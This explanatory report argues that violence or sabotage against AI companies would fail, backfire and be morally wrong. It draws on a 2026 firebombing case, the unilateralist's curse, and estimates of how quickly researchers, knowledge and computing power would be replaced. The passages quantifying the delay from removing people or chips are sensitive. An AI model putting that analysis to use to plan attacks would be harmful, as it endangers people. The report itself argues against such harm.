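# Why Violence Against AI Developers Would Backfire: The Strategic and Moral Arguments

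## The argument and the events behind it

Opponents of violence against AI developers argue that attacking AI companies or their staff would fail to prevent an AI catastrophe, would make one more likely, and would be morally wrong. Many of them fear such a catastrophe themselves. They are partly responding to a claim they have faced for years, that anyone who truly believed AI could kill everyone would already be attacking AI companies.

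The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and whose chief executive is Sam Altman. Their engineers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing out its behavior line by line. Nobody fully understands what all those numbers do. People who expect extinction start from this lack of understanding. They think developers may build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, perhaps by letting AI systems design their own successors. They doubt that methods for controlling weaker systems would work on it. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but a superintelligence that escaped control might kill everyone before they could. Hundreds of scientists and public figures have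 signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war. Others think that superintelligence will not arrive, or that controlling it will be manageable.

### Who makes the challenge, and what it assumes

Opponents of AI regulation make this argument, and so do some "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Some of them mean it as a taunt, but other people raise it in good faith. One participant in an online discussion compared people who worry about AI with ethical vegans, who dislike hearing that their rhetoric points toward attacks on factory farms, and asked why violence should be taboo if it seems to follow from the worldview. Another replied that they had never heard anyone sincerely defend that conclusion, though people often said that someone else's views implied violence. People who claim that worry about AI implies violence rarely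 share that worry.

People sometimes make this argument to show that those who warn of extinction from AI are insincere, since they would turn violent if they believed their own warnings, and they are peaceful. At other times people use it to claim that the belief must be false, or that nobody should voice it, because it leads to violence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known people giving such warnings, treats this second version as a plain fallacy. Whether a superhuman AI would kill people depends on facts about AI, and those facts do not change because somebody might use them to excuse violence.

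The charge of insincerity fails for a different reason, which is that it tacitly assumes violence would help. Yudkowsky gives the example of a parent whose child has terminal cancer. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, they have no reason to kill puppies, because that would not cure the cancer. One reader objected that the example is too easy. Someone who attacks an AI executive sees the executive as part of the cause, so a closer parallel would be a crusader against cancer who attacks smokers. The objection is fair, because the example shows only that desperation cannot make an act useful. Whether attacking an AI executive would be useless depends on how AI development works.

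He also draws a comparison with nuclear weapons. In 1945 many people feared that if every country acquired them, somebody would eventually use them. Governments responded by building a system of treaties and inspections. Those who were afraid did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity, because that would not have changed the incentives for proliferation.

### Violence, sabotage and the question of property

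In this report, *violence* means force against people, or force against property that destroys it or puts people at risk. *Sabotage* means deliberately damaging or disabling equipment, facilities or computer systems in order to stop work. Burning down a laboratory is both violence and sabotage, while a cyberattack that halts work without endangering anyone is only sabotage. *Private force* is force that individuals or groups use without legal authority. *Lawful force* is force that a state uses under public rules that people can learn and obey. Lobbying for a law, suing a company and harshly criticizing its executives are none of these, although the law, once passed, would be backed by lawful force.

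Some people would limit "violence" to harming people. They argue that hurting a person is a distinct and graver act than breaking a thing, and that English has no other everyday word for it. Campaigners who also count property damage as violence mostly give practical reasons. Many people already call arson violent, and a movement with a violent reputation cannot repair it by arguing about definitions. Attacks on property can also escalate, because the law commonly allows owners to defend what they own with proportionate force. Fire is also hard to contain. Activists associated with the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental network, set fire to buildings, which is difficult to do without some risk to people. Stop AI, a protest group that wants to halt the technology, counts property damage as violence in its policy. Graffiti is a borderline case, and most people would probably call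 it vandalism.

These are good reasons for a movement to give up property damage, whether or not it is called violence. They do less to settle what "violence" means. Burning an empty shed is still a lesser wrong than burning a house with people asleep in it, and a definition of violence that includes both should not obscure that difference.

### Events from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an international halt to the training of the largest AI systems. To enforce it, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Some critics turned this into a call for "bombing datacenters", a phrase that does not appear in the article. The misquotation leaves out that Yudkowsky was describing states enforcing a treaty after diplomacy has failed, and someone who read only the misquotation could take it as encouragement to private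 attackers.

Other critics claimed that Yudkowsky proposed to "nuke" data centers. This is also a misquotation, though it has slightly more basis. Yudkowsky once gave an off-the-cuff example of a hypothetical treaty between the United States and China that involved the use of nuclear weapons. He later withdrew the example and apologized for it.

The first credible threat of violence in the name of AI safety came in 2025, when a former leader of Stop AI disappeared after hinting at violent intentions toward OpenAI. The group had professed nonviolence since its founding, and its members liked to cite research on the success of peaceful movements. People in the movement treated the threat as an emergency, and at least one advocate of reducing AI risk phoned AI companies to warn their security teams.

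Early on April 10, 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. Prosecutors say the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. According to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), authorities allege that the bomb set an exterior gate on fire and that Moreno-Gama went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was injured. By early May, officials had not said whether Altman was home during the attack.

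On April 13, federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with trying to destroy property with explosives, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, and with having an unregistered firearm, which carries a maximum of 10 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). They allege that he traveled to California to kill Altman. They also allege that police found a document on him containing a call to kill AI executives and investors, a list of names and addresses, an admission of the attempt on Altman's life and an appeal for others to join in.

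The state charges are heavier. AP reports that they carry sentences of 19 years to life. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) also lists arson and explosives offenses. Barr (2026), in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO*, identifies Altman and a security guard as the alleged intended victims. Barr adds that gunfire struck the same home a few days after the firebombing, when Moreno-Gama was already under arrest.

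The dispute over property arose immediately in the court case. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes Diamond Ward, the public defender, calling the case "a property crime at best" because no one was hurt. The judge considered Moreno-Gama a danger to the public and kept him in custody. A firebomb thrown at an occupied house plainly puts people at risk, so the attack fits the wider definition of violence even if it is called a property crime. The label is very important to the attempted murder charge, though, because prosecutors must prove an intent to kill.

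Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on May 5. Ward told reporters that Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI, and that he had acted during a mental health crisis and had not wanted to harm anyone. Courthouse News reported that the judge in the federal case set a preliminary hearing for May 12. It is also unclear whether he had help. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that investigators were trying to identify a young woman who had called his hotel to request a late checkout.

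At a state hearing on July 8, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, or treatment in place of ordinary prosecution, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Ward said that the defense was not currently seeking diversion, and that Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set August 19 for the state preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. As of the July hearing, no jury had heard the case, and the law presumes Moreno-Gama innocent.

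People who make the challenge can cite the attack as an example, though an imperfect one. According to court filings, Moreno-Gama wrote of "impending extinction", so he held the belief. If the defense is right about psychosis, his conduct reveals little about what that belief leads a clear-thinking person to do. If the prosecution is right about the planning and the motive, at least one person did draw the violent conclusion. But if the challenge were sound, we would expect many more cases, because many people have held the belief for years. An advocate who has worked among them knew of no earlier violent act in its name.

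### Three separate claims

People who reject violence against AI developers often run together three claims that need different evidence.

Testing the claim that violence would not work requires estimating how fast AI development would have moved with and without a given person, machine or company. The useful evidence is about how research communities and industries recover from sudden losses. The claim has a strong form, that an attack would gain no time, and a weak form, that it would gain some time but too little to change the outcome. Yudkowsky defends the weak form. He thinks others would soon replace anyone who was removed, and that closing a twentieth of AI research would lead to the same outcome slightly later. That may not reassure someone who hopes alignment research or diplomacy could use the extra months.

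The claim that violence would make things worse is about the reactions to an attack, such as changes in public opinion, government policy and how companies treat their critics. Experiments can measure some of these reactions, and the history of other movements gives rough comparisons. Both kinds of evidence are indirect, because no one can observe what would have happened in 2026 without the firebombing.

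Suppose an attack lowers the chance of catastrophe by *b* through delay and raises it by *c* through its other effects, so that the net change in risk is *c* − *b*. "It would not work" means that *b* is close to zero. "It would make things worse" means that *c* is greater than *b*, which can be true even if the delay is real. For example, an attack might delay development by a month but prevent a treaty. If *b* is zero, any harm to the cause is enough to make things worse. A more modest position is that violence does less good than peaceful work would with the same effort, which can hold even if *c* is slightly smaller than *b*.

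The claim that violence would be wrong is a moral one, so data on outcomes cannot settle it alone. Philosophers test moral claims against principles, judgments about particular cases and other moral claims. A strict consequentialist judges acts only by their results, so their answer depends heavily on *b* and *c*. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong in themselves, and on their view attempted murder is wrong even where it would succeed.

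When Yudkowsky argued mainly that violence would fail, some listeners thought he was hinting that he would approve of it if it succeeded. He denied this and pointed to his older argument that good ends do not justify such means among humans. He led with the practical argument because a moral appeal persuades people who already share the morals, whereas "it would not work" is addressed to everyone, including someone considering an attack. However, a person restrained only by the practical argument could turn to violence if new evidence suggested it would work.

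### What a taunt reveals

Before and after the April attack, some accelerationists posted messages goading people who fear extinction to act on their fear. Yudkowsky sees these taunts as another reason to avoid violence. He reasons that people who taunt an opponent into a fight expect to gain from it. If these posters thought violence would hurt AI progress more than it helped them politically, he argues, they would be frightened and keep quiet, so they must expect it to help their side. He advises young people tempted by the taunts to ignore what the posts urge and to believe, as the posters do, that violence would help the accelerationists.

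This works only if the taunter thinks somebody might really respond, cares which side wins, and is right about who would benefit. Many taunts fail the first condition. A person who says "you would be violent if you meant it" to expose a hypocrite expects the hypocrite to do nothing, so the remark doesn't show what the speaker thinks an attack would achieve. Other taunters are joking. One reader pointed out that a post Yudkowsky had quoted was a joke that made Yudkowsky's own point. A serious taunter can also be wrong about who would benefit, since someone can be good at provoking people without understanding social movements.

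The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much more often people post taunts when violence would help their side than when it would not. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that violence helps accelerationists. If taunts are twice as likely when it does, seeing some should raise that estimate to about 67 percent. If jokers and point-scorers would post just as often either way, the estimate should stay at 50 percent. Yudkowsky notes that other accelerationists objected to the goading, so the taunts do not show what most of that side expects. The taunts are still a reason to be wary of an opponent's advice.

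## The unilateralist's curse as a case against acting alone

When any one of many well-meaning people can act alone, harmful acts tend to happen too often, because the person who most overrates an act is the most likely to do it. This tendency is called the *unilateralist's curse*. Anyone considering an attack on an AI company would have to estimate its effect on the chance of catastrophe, and the estimate would contain some error. Many people fear extinction from AI, and an attack could happen even if only one of them thought it would help.

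*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates the problem with a group of unselfish scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, since the details could help someone build a weapon. One believes that publication would help people prepare defenses and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The paper also gives a real case from 1859, when Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

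### How the model works

Suppose that N people could each carry out some act. Its true value, V*, is positive if the act would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. For an attack that lowers the risk of catastrophe by *b* and raises it by *c*, V* is *b* − *c*. Nobody knows V*. Each person's estimate equals V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and each person acts if their estimate is above zero.

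When V* is negative, a person acts only if their error is larger than −V*, which is what it takes to push the estimate above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. Each person then refuses with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N people refuse is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, so the probability that at least one acts is

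P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, a V* of −1 means the harm is about as large as a typical error. One person facing such an act goes ahead by mistake 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent, and with five it is 58 percent. At V* = −2, each person is 98 percent likely to refuse, yet among 100 people the chance that at least one acts is 90 percent.

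| True value | 1 person | 5 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 90% | almost 100% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% | 74% |

*The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), proves that P, the probability that at least one agent acts, approaches certainty as N, the number of agents, grows. The exception is when errors have an upper limit and the act is so harmful that even the largest possible error couldn't make it seem worthwhile.

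The people in this model are not reckless, since their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, and the average of 100 estimates would be close to the truth. But whether the act happens depends on the highest estimate, which among 100 is typically about 2.5 above the truth. Good acts don't have this problem. If V* is +1 and five people follow their own estimates, the act fails to happen only if all five are too pessimistic, which has a chance of about one in 10,000.

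The unilateralist's curse resembles what economists call the winner's curse in auctions. When several people bid for something of uncertain value, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and will pay too much. The same statistics apply in the unilateralist's curse, even though the people involved want to do good rather than make a profit.

### What a careful person would do

A sensible bidder allows for the winner's curse by asking what the object is worth *given that nobody else bid as much*, and so bids less. Someone thinking of acting alone can likewise ask what the act is worth given that everyone else who could do it has declined. The decision matters only in that case, since otherwise someone else will do it anyway, and the others' refusal is evidence that the act is a bad idea.

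Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much extra caution this requires. They assume that true values follow a normal distribution around zero, with the same spread as the errors. If only one person can act, that person should do so on any estimate above zero. With two people, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1. If all four adopt that threshold, the chance that somebody carries out an act with a V* of −1 falls from about 50 percent to 9 percent, while an act with a V* of +1 still happens 94 percent of the time.

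These thresholds assume that good and bad acts are equally common. If acts of a certain kind are usually harmful, so that their true values center on −1, even someone who is the only person able to act should require an estimate above 1 before acting.

The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse affects only altruists who naively follow their own impressions, though people often present it as a danger for any group of altruists. Suppose five scientists are deciding whether to publish a risky paper. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad before they form their impressions, each of which is right 75 percent of the time. A scientist with a favorable impression imagines that the other four have stayed silent because their impressions were unfavorable. In that case, the chance that publication is good is under 4 percent, so the scientist stays silent too.

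This reasoning undermines itself if everyone follows it. If all five would stay silent whatever they thought, nobody learns anything from their silence, and each has reason to trust their own impression again. In the stable outcome, people with favorable impressions act only some of the time. With 15 people, and if publishing wrongly is as bad as staying silent wrongly, each person with a favorable impression would publish about 15 percent of the time. A harmful paper would still come out about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone followed their own impression. A majority vote among the same 15 people would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

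The evidence that people reason this way is mixed. The essay cites a jury experiment in which individuals considered when their vote would matter, and a study of federal auctions in which firms bid fairly rationally. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares several theories with bids from auction experiments that Holt and Sherman published in 1994. Where the winner's curse applied, bids averaged 3.78, while the rational bid was 3. Where it did not apply, they averaged 2.03, close to the rational bid of 2. This means the participants overbid because they failed to consider what winning would reveal, rather than from eagerness to buy. Companies that bid often can learn from their losses, but a person planning a first attack has had no such practice, so the experiments are probably the better guide to how that person would reason.

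### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias if everyone followed it. They describe three models for doing this.

In *collective deliberation*, people pool their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. This can be slow, the people involved may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree at the end. Under the *meta-rationality* model, each person adjusts their beliefs to account for others' disagreement, as the careful bidder does, but the authors doubt that most people could do the necessary calculations. *Moral deference*, which the authors sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought", is less demanding because people may keep their own opinion as long as they let the group decide what happens.

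Even an arbitrary rule of deference, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would remove the curse, because only one person could then make the fatal mistake. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" instead favors obeying existing laws and customs or holding a majority vote. Where no vote is possible, it would allow a person to act only if they honestly expect that a majority would approve. It cites the American microbiologists who paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974 until a conference at Asilomar could agree on safety guidelines. A rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, could treat such norms as moral rules.

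An attack on an AI developer would violate all of these norms. The law forbids it, secrecy cuts the attacker off from people who might point out a mistake, and an honest attacker would expect to lose a vote among people who share the fear of extinction. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that counting only the votes of people with the means to act would skew the result, because some people never acquired the means because they thought the act was wrong. It may be fairer to include everyone the act would affect, and an attack meant to change the future of AI would affect everybody.

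### Sabotage as a kind of veto

The curse also arises when any one person can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel promised to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed there. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council has a similar power to block a resolution. The person with the lowest estimate of a project's value decides whether it goes ahead, so good projects fail too often. If a project with a true value of +1 needs five people to cooperate, and each acts on their own estimate, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of them will wrongly block it.

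A saboteur also tries to stop what others want to continue, but an attack on one company is not a real veto, because its competitors can carry on. If building superintelligence is a terrible project, as someone who expects extinction would believe, then vetoing it would be good, because the value of blocking a project is the value of the project with its sign reversed. The value of an attack has to be estimated separately, because even if AI development would be disastrous, an attack could make the disaster more likely.

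### When doom seems nearly certain

Some people argue that none of this matters if extinction is almost certain, because there is nothing left to lose. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, by thezvi, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute making the general point that "High stakes don’t transform bad strategies into good ones."

Pessimism about humanity's survival does not reduce the harm an attack could do. If a person thinks the chance of survival is 2 percent, an attack that lowered it to 1 percent would halve that chance, and the expected loss of life would be the same as if an attack had lowered it from 90 percent to 89.

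Someone who thinks the chance of survival is exactly zero cannot use that to justify violence, since violence would fail too. If they think an attack might succeed, they already believe survival is possible. They then have to consider other ways humanity could survive, such as a treaty, a breakthrough in controlling AI or an error in their own reasoning about the danger, and whether an attack would make any of these less likely or less useful.

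A better argument from despair still fails, because it depends on odds too small to estimate reliably. If the chance of survival is 2 percent, an attack can lower it by at most two percentage points but could in principle raise it by up to 98, so even a long shot might be worthwhile. Suppose an attack has a one in 1,000 chance of raising survival to 50 percent, and otherwise lowers it to 1.8 percent. The expected gain is about 0.05 percentage points and the expected loss is about 0.2, so the attack is a bad bet. It would break even if the chance of success were about one in 240, but nobody can reliably tell that from one in 1,000 for an act with almost no precedent. When errors are this large compared with the chance being estimated, and many people are estimating it, someone will easily conclude that a bad bet is good.

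A desperate person's estimate is also likely to be too high because it leaves out ways to survive that they have not thought of. Some people who fear AI talk about "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games, where outs are the cards that could still save a losing hand. In the online discussion *Okay, but isn’t “playing to your outs” encouraging people to do crazy or violent things?*, one participant warns that the outs a person knows about may be a small share of those that exist. Somebody who gambles on one out can ruin other outs without noticing.

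### Objections to the argument

The formula takes V* as an input, so the case that V* is negative has to come from other evidence. If an attack on an AI company really would reduce the risk, the model gives no reason to think it harmful. But the model does show that one person's confidence in acting is poor evidence when many others could have acted and did not.

Other people's refusals are also weaker evidence than they are in the model, where people refuse only because they expect harm. Real people may refuse because they fear prison, because they think violence is wrong whatever it achieves, or because the idea never occurred to them. We can therefore infer little from their inaction about whether an attack would work. The public arguments of people who have thought about the consequences are more useful. thezvi reports that the vast majority of prominent people who worry about extinction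 from AI condemn violence, and many argue that it would fail. But they have reputations to protect and would probably condemn it in public even if they had doubts.

Their errors may also be correlated, since many of them read the same few writers. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90 percent take their opinions from one guru. An act the guru favors will seem to have broad support, although only one person has judged it. With 100 people and a V* of −2, somebody acts 90 percent of the time if all the errors are independent, but a little under 40 percent of the time if half the variance in each person's error comes from a shared source. So a close-knit movement is less exposed to the curse than the basic formula suggests, but its agreement is also weaker evidence. The commenters advise people to keep thinking independently and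 to act together.

The best arguments against the principle of conformity come from history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not at all clear that the world would have been better off if everyone had followed their principle. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have concluded that he should keep quiet. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Galileo, who might have had to obey the Catholic Church under the principle, and they call this implication embarrassing.

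They offer several replies. People may remember the lone dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the others. Past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them toward the right amount of independence. And the result of an imagined vote depends on who takes part, since many members of the public might have wanted Ellsberg to publish. That last reply is the most convincing, and it matters for whistleblowers inside AI companies, because a rule of deferring only to colleagues would help a company hide its mistakes. It gives much less support to someone planning violence, because a leak lets other people decide what to do with the information, while an attack tries to take the decision away from them.

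*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes the historical objection further. It cites Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Ignaz Semmelweis, a medical reformer who promoted handwashing; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who treated a warning of a nuclear attack as a false alarm. The essay argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that anyone who opposes an act should point to its specific harms instead of relying on a vague rule. This is a fair criticism of people who use the curse to discourage every unusual idea. However, none of these acts was a killing, so they don't support killing someone to prevent a disaster that may be years away. One commenter said that in every assassination of an important person they could think of, they would have preferred the victim to live. This is only one person's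 recollection, but it is more relevant than the essay's examples because it is about assassination.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. Society often has institutions that catch individual errors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to detect problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. By this standard, violence is less worrying than AI development, since every country has laws against attacking people. But the police often arrive after the damage is done, and an attack that destroyed the prospects for a treaty would be very hard to undo.

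### AI developers as unilateralists

The same objection applies to the people who run AI companies. Several companies could try to build superintelligence, and each decides for itself whether the benefits outweigh the danger. If building it is a mistake, the most optimistic company will make it, and everyone else will share the consequences. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted a lab insider who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The insider thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

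Developers often reply that a less careful rival would build the technology anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals who each believe that their own safety work is better. Suppose a catastrophe would do harm D, and a developer thinks its own system would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with probability π_rival. Believing that it is safer increases the developer's incentive to go first by D × (π_self − π_rival). If D is 1,000 and the probabilities are 60 and 50 percent, the extra incentive is 100, and doubling D doubles it. So the developers who worry most about catastrophe may feel the most pressure to hurry.

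Tan treats the race between AI developers as a case of the unilateralist's curse. The match is imperfect, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that an act has the same value whoever performs it, whereas Tan's developers care who goes first. But if two rivals are each hurrying because they believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is mistaken.

This criticism of AI companies also applies to an attacker who overrules everyone else based on a private estimate. Bostrom and colleagues warn that people who act alone on opposing judgments can end up in a harmful tug-of-war. They also point out that national laws may not be enough for a global danger, because the most permissive country can still go ahead. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky proposes a treaty that would gather the specialized chips for large AI systems into a limited number of data centers under international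 supervision. Such a treaty would keep the most optimistic company or its most desperate opponent from deciding for everyone else.

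## Whether removing people, machines or companies slows AI

*Replaceability* is the degree to which others would soon do the work of a person, machine or company that disappears. In April 2026, after the firebombing of Altman's home, Yudkowsky argued that violence would fail, and his argument depends on replaceability being high throughout the AI industry. He argues that if the head of Google DeepMind decided the work was too dangerous and tried to shut the company down, Google would appoint someone else. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would get jobs at other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed. If the person about to make the next discovery died, someone else would make a different one a few months later.

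None of these examples is an attack, but an attack would leave the same kind of gap for others to fill. It would also frighten people and provoke governments, and those reactions could matter more than the gap.

### Why partial success buys so little

A campaign that closes a tenth of the coal-fired power plants it targets still gets roughly a tenth of the benefit, because each closure keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is different because a single one, built anywhere, could kill everyone, so closing part of the AI industry would only postpone the deaths.

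Suppose several companies would each build superintelligence on a different date. In Yudkowsky's view, only the earliest date matters. Removing any company but the leader leaves that date unchanged, and removing the leader delays it only until the runner-up finishes. If the leader would have finished in March and the runner-up in May, the delay is two months. Someone who thinks a careful company could build superintelligence safely would also care which company finishes first, and attacks would not affect careful and careless companies equally.

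He adds that research speed is not proportional to the number of researchers. Some steps have to wait for others, and large groups often duplicate work. Suppose a breakthrough is three years away when 5 percent of researchers stop work for good and nobody replaces them. The breakthrough would come about eight weeks late if speed were proportional to headcount, but only about four weeks late if speed rose with the square root of headcount.

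### People

OpenAI nearly tested the claim about researchers in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back in charge within days. If the board had refused to reinstate him, much of OpenAI's research would probably have continued at Microsoft.

Economists have better evidence from the sudden deaths of scientists, because nobody could prepare for them. Among 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 112 who had died unexpectedly, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. It compared their coauthors with similar scientists whose own elite coauthors were still alive. After the deaths, the coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

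Coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's suffered the largest declines. Those whose star had strong ties to the main public funding agency did no worse than others, so the loss of a patron does not seem to explain the result. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost an "irreplaceable source of ideas". This is clear evidence that stars are not fully replaceable, at least for the people who worked with them.

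The death of a leading scientist can reduce collaborators' output but draw people with new ideas into the field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Collaborators published less in those subfields afterwards, but scientists who had never worked with them published more, by 8.6 percent on average in the working-paper version. Many of the additional papers came from newcomers to the subfield, and these papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive. These results suggest that removing a leader is a poor way to slow a field.

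It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Most biomedical researchers work in small, fairly independent subfields, and Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few huge teams dominate. The most advanced AI research is also expensive and takes place in a few large organizations. An outsider with a good idea cannot easily train a frontier model, although an experienced researcher can join a company that does.

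Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, studied larger losses, which occurred when the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many more people than others. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage was long-lasting. Losing star scientists was especially harmful.

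This is also evidence that scientists are not fully replaceable, but it measures the loss to German universities rather than to science as a whole. Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and continued their work abroad. Yudkowsky expects AI researchers to do much the same if one company or country closes its laboratories. A death removes the person's skill everywhere, so the sudden deaths are a closer comparison for an assassination. Collaborators suffered a lasting loss after those deaths, but there was no sign that a field stopped.

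### Knowledge

Yudkowsky's claim about the next discovery resembles an old idea in the sociology of science. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus. Charles Darwin had worked on natural selection for about twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing the same theory in 1858. If Darwin had died in 1850, biologists would still have had the theory eight years later, though without the mass of evidence Darwin collected.

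Such a list cannot show how common simultaneous discovery is, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. The sociologist Robert Merton replied that someone else would have made many of those solitary discoveries if the first discoverer had not published, since scientists usually drop a problem once they learn that someone has solved it. That is plausible but hard to test. The list is also little help in estimating how long the world would have waited for the second discoverer, which is mostly what someone who wants to delay AI cares about.

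For AI, the progress of open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long others would take to catch up. Their developers publish the numbers that make up each model, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared them with the best closed models, which companies sell access to but don't release. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

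Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. In cybersecurity, open-weight models are six to seven months behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of a research group that tracks AI progress. Once a developer has released a model, people around the world can keep copies, so losing that developer later would not erase what it had learned.

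The leading companies are even closer to one another. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 on an index that combines many tests, while Google's best scored 166. Mozilla equates a gap of eight points on this index with about four months, so three points would be about six weeks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that a new Anthropic model reached 174 in November, which widened the gap again. Judging by these scores, losing the leading company would set the field back by weeks or a few months.

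The true delay could be longer. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Followers also save time because a result is easier to reproduce once someone has shown that it is possible. If the leader vanished, the runner-up would lose this advantage and might slow down.

### Computing power

If a company closes, others can use its chips or buy the ones it had planned to buy. They would want to, because computing capacity is scarce. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) describes demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for running AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. The buyers also have money. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing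 in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

The loss of the chips themselves is a different matter, since nobody else can use them and manufacturers already have buyers for what they make. Here the growth of the industry limits the delay. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated in October that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity doubles every T months and a fraction f of it disappears, the time needed to grow back to the earlier level is

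delay = T × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

If T is nine months, losing 5 percent of the world's capacity for any reason causes a delay of about 20 days, and losing 20 percent causes a delay of about three months.

| Share of world capacity lost | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 days | 20 days | 41 days |
| 20% | 69 days | 88 days | 176 days |

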